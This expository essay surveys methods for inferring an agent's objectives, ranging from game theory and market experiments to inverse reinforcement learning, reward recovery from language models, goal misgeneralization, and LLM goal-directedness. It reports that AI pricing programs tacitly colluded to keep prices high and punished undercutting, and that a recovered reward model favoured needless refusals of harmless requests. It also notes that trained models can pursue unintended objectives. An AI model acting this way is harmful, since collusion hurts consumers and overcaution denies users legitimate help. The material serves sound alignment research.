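A keeper who always covered the strong side would be easy to beat, because kickers would aim at the weak side and score 95 percent of the time. Always covering the weak side would be almost as bad. The keeper therefore has to mix, and in equilibrium his mix leaves the kicker with nothing to gain from favoring either side. If g is the share of penalties on which the keeper goes to the weak side, then

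58.3g + 95.0(1 − g) = 92.9g + 69.9(1 − g)

The left side is the kicker's chance of scoring if he aims at his weak side, and the right side is his chance if he aims at his strong side. Collecting terms gives 59.7g = 25.1, so g is 42.0 percent. The kicker has to leave the keeper equally indifferent. If k is the share of kicks to the weak side, then

58.3k + 92.9(1 − k) = 95.0k + 69.9(1 − k)

This gives 59.7k = 23.0, so k is 38.5 percent. If both players mix in these proportions, about 79.6 percent of penalties should go in.

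| Choice of the weak side | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| Kickers | 38.5% | 40.0% |

The scoring rates come from the same penalties as the observed choices, but the calculation doesn't use how often players chose each side, so the columns could have disagreed. It also predicts how players' choices should change when the scoring rates change. Kickers score 58.3 percent of the time when both players choose the weak side. If practice raised that to 68.3 percent, keepers should cover the weak side 50 percent of the time, and kickers should aim there on 46 percent of kicks.

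Palacios-Huerta also tested 22 kickers and 20 keepers separately, each with at least 30 penalties. In equilibrium, a player should do equally well on both sides. Three of the 42 players failed this test at the 5 percent level, and about two would fail by chance. But the individual tests could easily miss a real difference. One kicker scored 90 percent on his weak side and 75 percent on his strong side, yet he passed because he had taken only 30 penalties. The results for all the players together are better evidence.

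The players' choices also didn't depend on what they or their opponents had done before. People in laboratory experiments usually switch sides too often when they try to be unpredictable, and a 2001 study of tennis serves found the same habit in professionals. Soccer players probably don't solve equations either, but like the billiard player they have practiced one task for years, and they keep records of their opponents' penalties.

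The goal of scoring doesn't by itself explain why a kicker chooses the weak side 38.5 percent of the time, because every mix scores equally well against a keeper who mixes correctly. The kicker stays near 38.5 percent because of how keepers would respond if he strayed. If kickers aimed at each side half the time, keepers could always cover the weak side and cut the scoring rate from 79.6 to 75.6 percent. At the observed 40 percent, keepers could cut it by only half a percentage point, which few of them would notice.

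### Shoppers and traders who choose at random

A successful prediction shows that the goal was sufficient to produce the outcome, but not that it was necessary. One way to test whether it was necessary is to remove the goal and see whether the outcome still occurs.

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker showed that demand curves slope down (people buy less of something when its price rises) mostly because of what people can afford. Economists usually derive this slope from the assumption that consumers maximize their satisfaction. Suppose many shoppers each have $12 and divide it at random between bread and milk. On average they spend $6 on bread, which buys six loaves at $1 each. If the price rises to $2, the same $6 buys three. The demand curve slopes down even though nobody weighed bread against milk. Simon quoted Becker's result in his lecture because it meant that a downward-sloping demand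 curve is not evidence that anyone maximizes.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied what happens in an auction when traders have no goal. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, a review of such models, describes the setup. Twelve traders could buy or sell units of an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for a unit, each seller had a private cost, and anyone could call out a price at any moment. A trade took place when a bid met or passed an offer. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and computer programs in others. These "zero-intelligence" programs had no memory or strategy and called out random whole numbers from 1 to 200. Some of the programs also could not bid above their value as buyers or ask less than their cost as sellers.

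Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. The students and the restricted programs both came close to 99 percent, and the unrestricted programs did worse.

A small market shows how each rule helps. Suppose three buyers value a unit at $10, $8 and $3, and three sellers have costs of $2, $5 and $9. Total gains are largest, at 18 − 7 = $11, when the $10 and $8 buyers buy from the $2 and $5 sellers. Without the restriction, the $3 buyer might buy from the $9 seller, which would reduce the total by $6. The restriction keeps every price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, so no trade can reduce the total. But it would still allow the $10 buyer to trade with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $5 seller and the $3 buyer with the $2 seller, for gains of only $5. The auction makes this unlikely because the best bid and the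 best offer trade first. The $9 seller can't offer less than $9, which other sellers will usually undercut, and the $3 buyer can't outbid the other two buyers for long.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Their comparison supports this because the programs had no goal that could have produced the efficiency. High efficiency in a market of people is therefore weak evidence that those people were maximizing well. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, found similar results in an economy where traders exchange one good for another.

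The restriction is less clearly part of the market's rules. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint, but Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that a budget limits a buyer to the money she has, which may be far more than the good is worth to her. An auction house can stop someone with $50 from bidding $60, but it can't stop her from bidding $40 for something she values at $10, because it doesn't know how much she values it. The restriction therefore describes a trader who refuses to make a loss. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that the programs are more rational than people had believed.

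This objection seems right, so the experiment shows that traders need some regard for their own interests, but much less than the standard theory assumes. Refusing to trade at a loss was enough, much as making some profit was enough for Alchian's firms to survive.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random programs' prices converged. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 1.70 in markets of human traders and 8.53 in markets of random programs. Gode and Sunder had counted prices as converging partly because trades late in a period took place near the equilibrium price. But the programs learned nothing from one period to the next, so each new period began with widely varying prices again. When Gjerstad simulated traders who used recent trades to estimate which prices others would accept, and then chose the most profitable, the standard deviation was 1.74.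 Random trading can explain who ends up with the goods, but not why prices become steady.

Efficiency also drops when traders trade in several linked markets at once, according to research that Ladley reviews. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) now describes some market outcomes as robust to traders' intelligence and others as sensitive to it. We therefore have to test each outcome before attributing it to traders' goals.

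### When the same incentives allow several outcomes

Incentives don't always determine a market's outcome, even when everyone maximizes perfectly. If farmers bring their produce to town on the day they expect buyers, and buyers come on the day they expect farmers, then Saturday and Sunday are both possible equilibria. We need history or an announcement to explain why everyone comes on Saturday in particular, since the wish to trade explains only why they come on the same day.

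Prices can be undecided in the same way. Imagine a market with thousands of people like Ann, who each own 2 loaves of bread and 0.77 bottles of wine, and equally many like Bob, who each own 0.77 loaves and 2 bottles. If Ann ends up with b loaves and w bottles, her satisfaction is

b − 1 / (8w⁸)

so she badly wants about one bottle of wine and beyond that would rather have bread. Bob is the reverse, wanting about one loaf and otherwise preferring wine. Everyone takes the price as given and makes the best trade available. Three different prices balance the market:

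| Price of a loaf | Each Ann gives | Each Bob gives |
|---|---|---|
| Half a bottle | 0.31 loaves | 0.15 bottles |
| One bottle | 0.23 loaves | 0.23 bottles |
| Two bottles | 0.15 loaves | 0.31 bottles |

At each of these three prices, the Anns want to sell exactly as much bread as the Bobs want to buy. Their goals don't determine which of the three the market reaches. If the price rises whenever buyers want more bread than sellers offer, the market will drift away from the middle price, and its starting point determines which of the other two it reaches.

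Oddly, the Anns in this example offer less bread when its price rises. The higher price makes them richer, so they keep more bread for themselves. This couldn't happen to Becker's shoppers, who had a fixed $12 to spend, whatever bread cost. In a whole economy, though, people's incomes depend on the prices of what they sell, including their labor.

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how strange market demand can become for this reason. They studied excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own. If p is the list of prices and z(p) the list of excess demands, individual maximization, under standard assumptions, guarantees little more than that

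- z(p) changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change;
- doubling every price leaves z(p) the same, since only relative prices matter;
- the total value of z(p) is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

Debreu proved that, as long as no price gets too close to zero, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some economy in which everyone maximizes utility, with no more consumers than goods. A single maximizing consumer has to choose consistently, which lets economists infer preferences from choices, but the combined demand of many such consumers can lack almost all of that consistency.

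Debreu's proof shows that assuming everyone maximizes doesn't rule out such strange behavior. It doesn't show that real markets behave this way, because Debreu chooses the consumers' tastes and possessions to produce whatever curve is wanted. An economist who predicts a single, stable price for wheat relies heavily on further facts that often hold, for instance that wheat is a small part of most people's spending and that few buyers also grow it.

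### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Several equilibria are also possible when a few sellers compete day after day. Suppose two gas stations each choose a high or a low price every morning. If both choose high, each makes $1,000 that day, and if both choose low, each makes $600. If only one chooses low, it makes $1,400 and the other makes $200. On a single day, the low price is more profitable whatever the rival does.

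Over many days, both stations can charge the high price until one undercuts the other, then charge the low price from then on. Undercutting then earns a station an extra $400 that day but loses it $400 on every later day. If each station values tomorrow's profit more than half as much as today's, neither gains by undercutting. But if both charge the low price every day, neither gains by charging the high price instead. Profit-seeking is therefore consistent with each station earning either $1,000 or $600 a day.

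Many companies now let software set their prices. In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete as sellers. Each program was designed to maximize only its own profit. It kept a running estimate of how profitable each price had been after each combination of recent prices, usually chose the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tried another. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through prices. After very long training, they consistently charged more than sellers would in a one-day equilibrium.

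The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both prices rose again over the following periods. This is evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than merely failed to learn that it was profitable.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because companies seldom disclose what software they use. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If margins had risen just because the software was better at finding the most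 profitable price, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits weaker competition, though it doesn't show whether the programs punished undercutting.

Programs built on language models can do the same without long training. In experiments first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked language models to set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. All the instructions asked for profit and none mentioned collusion, but small differences in wording changed how far prices rose above that level.

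The profit objective explains why the programs don't give the product away or set prices that would drive most customers off. It doesn't explain why prices were high rather than low, because profit-seeking sellers can end up at either. John Asker and colleagues showed this in 2022 by changing how simulated programs learned. Programs that learned only from the prices they had actually charged tended to reach high prices. Programs that also worked out what they would have earned at other prices ended up near the competitive level. Both kinds had the same objective, so the difference in prices came from the learning mechanism.

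High prices don't always require punishment either. In work presented in 2025, Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied a seller that commits to a standard learning program, which does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have. If a rival then chooses a profitable way to price against that program, both sellers' prices can rise well above the competitive level, even if the rival never reacts to what the first seller does. A regulator who looked only for threats and retaliation would miss this case.

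The high prices look more like the result of the programs optimizing for their joint profit than of each optimizing for its own. We can test this by giving one program a rival that keeps its price high whatever happens. If the program optimizes for joint profit, it will keep its own price high too, but if it optimizes for its own profit, it will undercut the rival once it has had time to learn that the rival never retaliates.

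## Inferring an objective that nobody has stated

We know what the pricing programs were built to maximize because their designers wrote it down. Nobody has written down what a shopper or a mouse wants, so we have to infer a goal from its choices. Economists have done this with purchases since the 1930s, and AI researchers with longer sequences of actions since about 2000. Both groups found that many different goals can fit the same choices.

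### What a shopping basket reveals

Suppose a shopper buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another. If she buys what she likes best, she likes the first basket at least as much as the second. Economists call this revealed preference, an approach that Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. It can fail when someone's purchases contradict each other:

| | Loaf | Bottle of milk | Ann buys | Beth buys |
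|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 4 loaves, 1 bottle | 1 loaf, 4 bottles |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 1 loaf, 4 bottles | 4 loaves, 1 bottle |

Ann spends $6 each week, and the other week's basket would have cost $9, so her choices don't conflict. Beth spends $9 each week, when the other week's basket would have cost $6. She seems to prefer the basket with more milk in week 1 and the one with more bread in week 2. If she always prefers more food to less, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases.

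In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that checking for contradictions of this kind is enough. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the condition in its modern form. It applies to every chain of purchases in which the shopper, each time she bought one basket, could also have afforded the next. When she bought the last basket, the first one must not have been cheaper. She could have been maximizing some utility function (a score for every possible basket) if and only if every chain meets this condition.

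Afriat's theorem also shows how to construct such functions. We look for a satisfaction level u for each purchase and a positive number λ, the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every pair of purchases k and s

u_s − u_k ≤ λ_k × (extra cost of basket s at the prices of purchase k)

For Ann the extra cost is $3 in both directions. If an extra dollar is worth one unit of satisfaction in both weeks, then u₁ can be up to 3 units above u₂ or up to 3 units below it. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't show which basket she likes better. Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set of utility functions that fit, because a single best estimate would hide this ambiguity.

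Passing the test can also be very weak evidence that anyone is maximizing. If a shopper's income changes but prices don't, she can't fail it as long as she spends all her money.

### From purchases to sequences of actions

Work on revealed preference mostly concerns single choices, but a mouse in a maze makes many moves before it reaches anything it wants. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the version of revealed preference for such sequences. It tries to infer the reward from the behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much of a given reward as possible.

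Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit an agent that behaves optimally. A reward fits if, for every situation s and every action a,

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it keeps behaving as observed, with later rewards counting for less. Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then behaves as observed. The agent must never be able to gain by deviating.

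If the reward is zero everywhere, every V and every Q is also zero, and the condition 0 ≥ 0 always holds. Any action is optimal for an agent that cares about nothing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of further experiments can rule out the zero reward. Afriat's test avoids the problem only by assuming that the shopper always wants more. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb, and some agents may be close to indifferent.

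Other ambiguities are harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 in any environment, because only the units and the zero point differ.

### An agent that always picks A

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well. Suppose we drop that assumption and watch an agent that always picks A over B. At least three accounts fit:

| What it wants | How it chooses | What it picks |
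|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the option it wants more | A |
| B | Takes the option it wants less | A |
| Nothing | Follows the rule "take A" | A |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this happens for all behavior. They call an agent's way of choosing actions a planner, p, which turns a reward R into behavior π. An observer sees only the behavior, π = p(R). For any behavior and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behavior. The one-line proof is to pick a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

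Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Suppose we add an option C, and the agent picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. It may like A best and choose well, or like C best and always choose the worse option. Both accounts fit all three choices. McGregor and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, gives a similar result by varying an agent's beliefs instead of its competence.

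How much this matters depends on what we want the goal for. All three accounts predict that the agent will pick A tomorrow, but someone who wanted to help the agent should give it A on one account and B on another. The accounts also make different predictions if the agent becomes better at choosing, because an agent that wanted B all along would switch to B. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with AI systems that try to serve people's preferences. If any reward is still possible, then whatever such a system does, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

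### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

"It wants B but always chooses badly" sounds contrived, so we might hope to reject it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and showed that this doesn't work:

1. Take the simplest account that fits the behavior. Adding one instruction, "run the planner on the reward", turns it into a program for the behavior itself.
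2. A few more instructions turn that program into the account "behave like this whatever the reward is", with a reward of zero.
3. This empty account is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest account of any kind.

We can also reverse the goals in any account that fits a person's behavior. We put a minus sign in front of every reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The predicted behavior stays the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

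The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, which excludes one invented so that the true account is a single character. Dennett ruled out the same trick when he refused to let the sender name a noisy frame "F". Penalizing slow programs doesn't make the inference work either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that a sensible account of a human being is much longer than the empty one. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine by less. This is only a conjecture, but even if the two accounts were nearly equal in length, simplicity alone couldn't reliably identify the sensible one. A compression test has the same limit, since it can compare accounts only if they predict different behavior in some situation.

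Yet people constantly judge what others want, and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we can't have learned all of these assumptions from watching behavior.

### Changing the maze

If we assume that the agent chooses well, experiments can quickly rule out many possible objectives. Amin and Singh describe an agent that takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. We can tell which by moving the walls. In one maze, the agent goes to y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by 20 percent, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, as much as x. If the agent still headed for x when x was 10 steps away and y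 was 4, y would be worth at most 26 percent as much.

An experimenter who can build any environment can do much better. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of places until she finds the best and the worst. She then has it choose between each remaining place and a gamble between those two. If the agent prefers a place to a 50 percent chance of the best, but not to a 75 percent chance, it values that place at between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Each new gamble halves this range. Because she can test all the places at once, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of places and ε is the error she will accept. For 100 places and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

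Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. From a single maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random.

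These results depend on the assumption that the agent is optimal in every maze. If the agent always chose the worse option, the same experiments would yield the reverse of its goals, to within 0.01. Agents are also most likely to lose competence in new environments, as KataGo did against ring attacks.

### Allowing for mistakes

Requiring perfect choices is unrealistic, so researchers often assume that agents make random mistakes but make serious ones less often. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses the same kind of formula as MacDermott and colleagues' mouse score, but the reward is also unknown. An action's probability is proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's value and η corresponds to the rationality parameter β.

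Suppose an agent picks A nine times in ten. Then η(Q_A − Q_B) must be ln 9, or about 2.2. Assuming that η is positive rules out an agent that wants B but usually picks A. We still can't tell whether the agent wants A a little and chooses carefully or wants A a lot and chooses carelessly. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis narrow the possibilities by specifying in advance which rewards and values of η are likely. In simulations, this let them find behavior that served an agent's goals better than the agent's own behavior did.

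The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. An observer who saw KataGo play only against ring attacks, and who assumed that its mistakes were random and usually minor, might conclude that its objective was to have its stones captured. One remedy is to learn from several agents with different weaknesses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a test with five demonstrators, each of which can name only one of the software tools a task needs and writes "unknown" for the others. But the paper cautions that systematic errors in demonstrations can still carry over into the inferred reward.

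Knowing how an agent works can reveal its objective when its choices fit more than one. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his betting that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to tell which goal she has. If she wants money, the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his behavior and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code reveals her goal only if the variables mean what their names suggest, which is much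 harder to establish for a brain or a neural network.

A system's history is also evidence of its objective, though less direct. If a designer rewarded an agent for picking A, it would be odd to suppose that the agent wants B and chooses badly. But the objective a system was selected for may differ from the one it pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about people, whose biases might have been good strategies for our ancestors. To infer our goals from that, we would have to assume that they match what evolution selected for, which they certainly don't.

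### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if we know an agent's goal and trust its judgment, we may not be able to predict its next choice, because that choice also depends on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied an AI that maximizes a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observed it. They worked out which decisions we can rule out when the environment changes.

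Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, S and T. In the original data, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure. S works for all of these patients and T for half of them. Suppose another drug brings every patient to that blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent respond at that level. If the AI believes that S would fail for all of them and T would work, it expects success rates of 40 percent for S and 20 + 60 = 80 percent for T. If it believes the reverse, it expects 100 percent for S and 20 percent for T. The advantage it sees in S could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't rule out either choice, even though S worked better for the patients observed at that blood pressure.

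When the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the lower limit is

P_S(success and z) − P_T(success and z) − (1 − P_T(z))

where z is the new blood pressure, P_S and P_T are shares of the patients originally observed on each treatment, and the last term is the share on T who did not have that blood pressure. Here it is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. We can be sure that the AI won't choose T only if the result is above zero. If 95 percent of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, it would be 0.95 − 0.475 − 0.05 = 0.425, and we could rule T out. Bellot and colleagues proved that the limit is exact, so no cleverer analysis of the same data could improve on it.

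Observing the AI in several environments can tighten the limits. Other changes loosen them:

| What we know | Least possible advantage of S | Least possible advantage of T |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goal and the exact change | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| That its real goal agrees with the observed one in at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about how its real goal relates to the observed one | −1 | −1 |
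| Its goal, but only that blood pressure will change somehow | −1 | −1 |

A limit of −1 is the lowest possible, so the observed behavior doesn't help at all in the last two rows. Bellot and colleagues also proved that an AI's behavior can never show that the AI sees its decisions as unfair, meaning that it would expect a different outcome for the same person in another group.

These limits allow for every belief that fits the data, however strange. In practice we may have good reasons to think some beliefs more likely than others, and Bellot and colleagues show that knowing some of the causal relationships can narrow the range. But such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the AI's choices.

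### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Researchers often know a good deal about how a language model was trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to score answers the way people would, and training pushes the language model toward high scores. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to infer such rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that infers a probability distribution over possible objectives rather than a single one, and narrows it with successive rounds of evidence.

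Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a model's answers before and after this training. The standard formula for the training implies that

reward = β ln(probability after / probability before) + c

where β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point, and c depends on the prompt but not on the answer. If training makes one answer ten times as likely and leaves another unchanged, the first must have scored higher by β ln 10, or 2.3β. Beigi and colleagues did not calculate these probabilities directly. They trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contained four answers from the earlier model, and used the network's scores as the reward.

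Beigi and colleagues tested their method of recovering rewards on five reward models whose scores they could look up. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the real ones did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed with them on 84 to 88 percent of paired comparisons. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no preference. A method that copied the trained model without building a separate reward came slightly closer, but people can inspect and change a recovered reward. In one recovered reward, the researchers found parts that favored needless refusals. Penalizing these in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, without making the model more likely to answer harmful ones.

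Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can explain the same change in behavior. They narrow the possibilities by assuming that training raised the reward, so their method could never reveal a model that was trained toward a different objective and learned it badly. The method also recovers only what this stage of training changed, not tendencies the model already had. To find the suspicious parts of a reward, they needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behavior, so the method may miss problems that nobody has thought of.

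According to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), it is an open question when a language model's behavior is enough to identify its reward, and how much harder this becomes in unfamiliar conditions. The paper suggests keeping every reward that fits the behavior and using the whole set to bound the probability of harmful actions. Even a perfectly recovered training reward would only be the objective used to select the model, which can pursue something else that happened to score well in training.

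## Checking which objective a trained AI model pursues

A model can earn almost all the available reward in training while pursuing an objective other than the intended one, as long as both objectives lead to the same behavior there. To find out which one it pursues, we have to test it in a situation where they lead to different behavior.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on many computer-generated levels, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally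 ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

They called this goal misgeneralization. A model's goal misgeneralizes when the model still acts competently in new conditions but does badly because it appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that fell into lava or got stuck would have lost its skill instead. The designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded exactly that. But moving right earned the same reward in every training level, so the training couldn't separate the two objectives.

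The agent still got some coins, because a character running right often bumps into one. *CoinRun* (2023), a later article about the game, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was pursuing the coin.

The agent's objective could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

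They also looked at the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the agent's learning. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and showing it a coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have correctly ruled out the coin but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Collecting keys had been a means to the reward, and the agent came across keys more often than it earned the reward, so it may have learned to pursue keys more easily.

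Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' test for distinguishing agents from devices to example paths through a small grid. The test assigned a probability above 99.9 percent that an agent had produced a path leading competently to the goal's old location. It assigned a probability of about 7 percent for a path that got stuck after the starting point changed. The test can therefore distinguish a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill, at least where the possible goals are few enough to list.

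The original training levels varied in many ways, but this variety didn't help because the coin was always at the end of the level. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then collected coins wherever they were.

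### Errors that come from predicting text

Knowing what to vary is harder when testing a language model, because people use it for so many tasks. One way to choose is to start from what the model learned to do. Most of its training consists of predicting the next word in internet text, a task also called autoregression. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training should affect a model's errors even on tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text. They compared this effect to the back pain that some biologists attribute to our four-legged ancestry.

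One of their tasks was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can decode a strange message as easily as an ordinary one. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse on strange messages, and used Bayes' rule to explain why:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

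The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely that message is as a piece of writing. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. A language model's estimates are less exact. If the correct message fits nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as likely as a piece of writing, the model will treat the wrong message as about 11 times as probable.

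The results matched the prediction. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51 percent of messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of those that were improbable strings of words. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide puzzle answers, than with rarer shifts. One message with a shift of 12 should have been decoded as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

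Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so they might have failed because they couldn't spell the words. McCoy and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to spell 1,000 words, and both got more than 99 percent right. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy.

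Despite these errors, decoding describes GPT-4's objective better than writing probable text does. If its objective had been to write probable text, any common sentence would have done, and it would hardly ever have produced the right one. Next-word prediction still helps explain where it goes wrong. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do the harder ones. Their analysis also left out the later stages of training.

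Those later stages soon became more important. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable.

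Some of the remaining effects appeared only on harder material. o1 sorted words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with *i*, it did better at the more common alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens (chunks of text) in its reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, although it got nearly all of both right. o1's behavior showed signs of both kinds of training that had shaped it.

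Tests of later reasoning models gave mixed results. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but when asked to encode one, it got the intermediate steps right and the final answer wrong. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, improved on English sentences but still failed on nonsense words. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to write better instructions for models, which helped most with uncommon shifts. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that the presentation of a problem still affected reasoning models, even though DeepSeek-R1 often recognized the underlying textbook problem.

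We can't infer from this how strong the effect is in the best models of late 2026. A model that decodes every message correctly could still be sensitive to probability, but researchers would need harder messages or a count of its reasoning tokens to detect that sensitivity.

### When a model can do better but doesn't

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) distinguished these causes by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 percent, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and take the average.

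The researchers also gave each model the separate task of finding the height of a single block. From its errors there, they simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured just as carefully during the larger task. They then calculated

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

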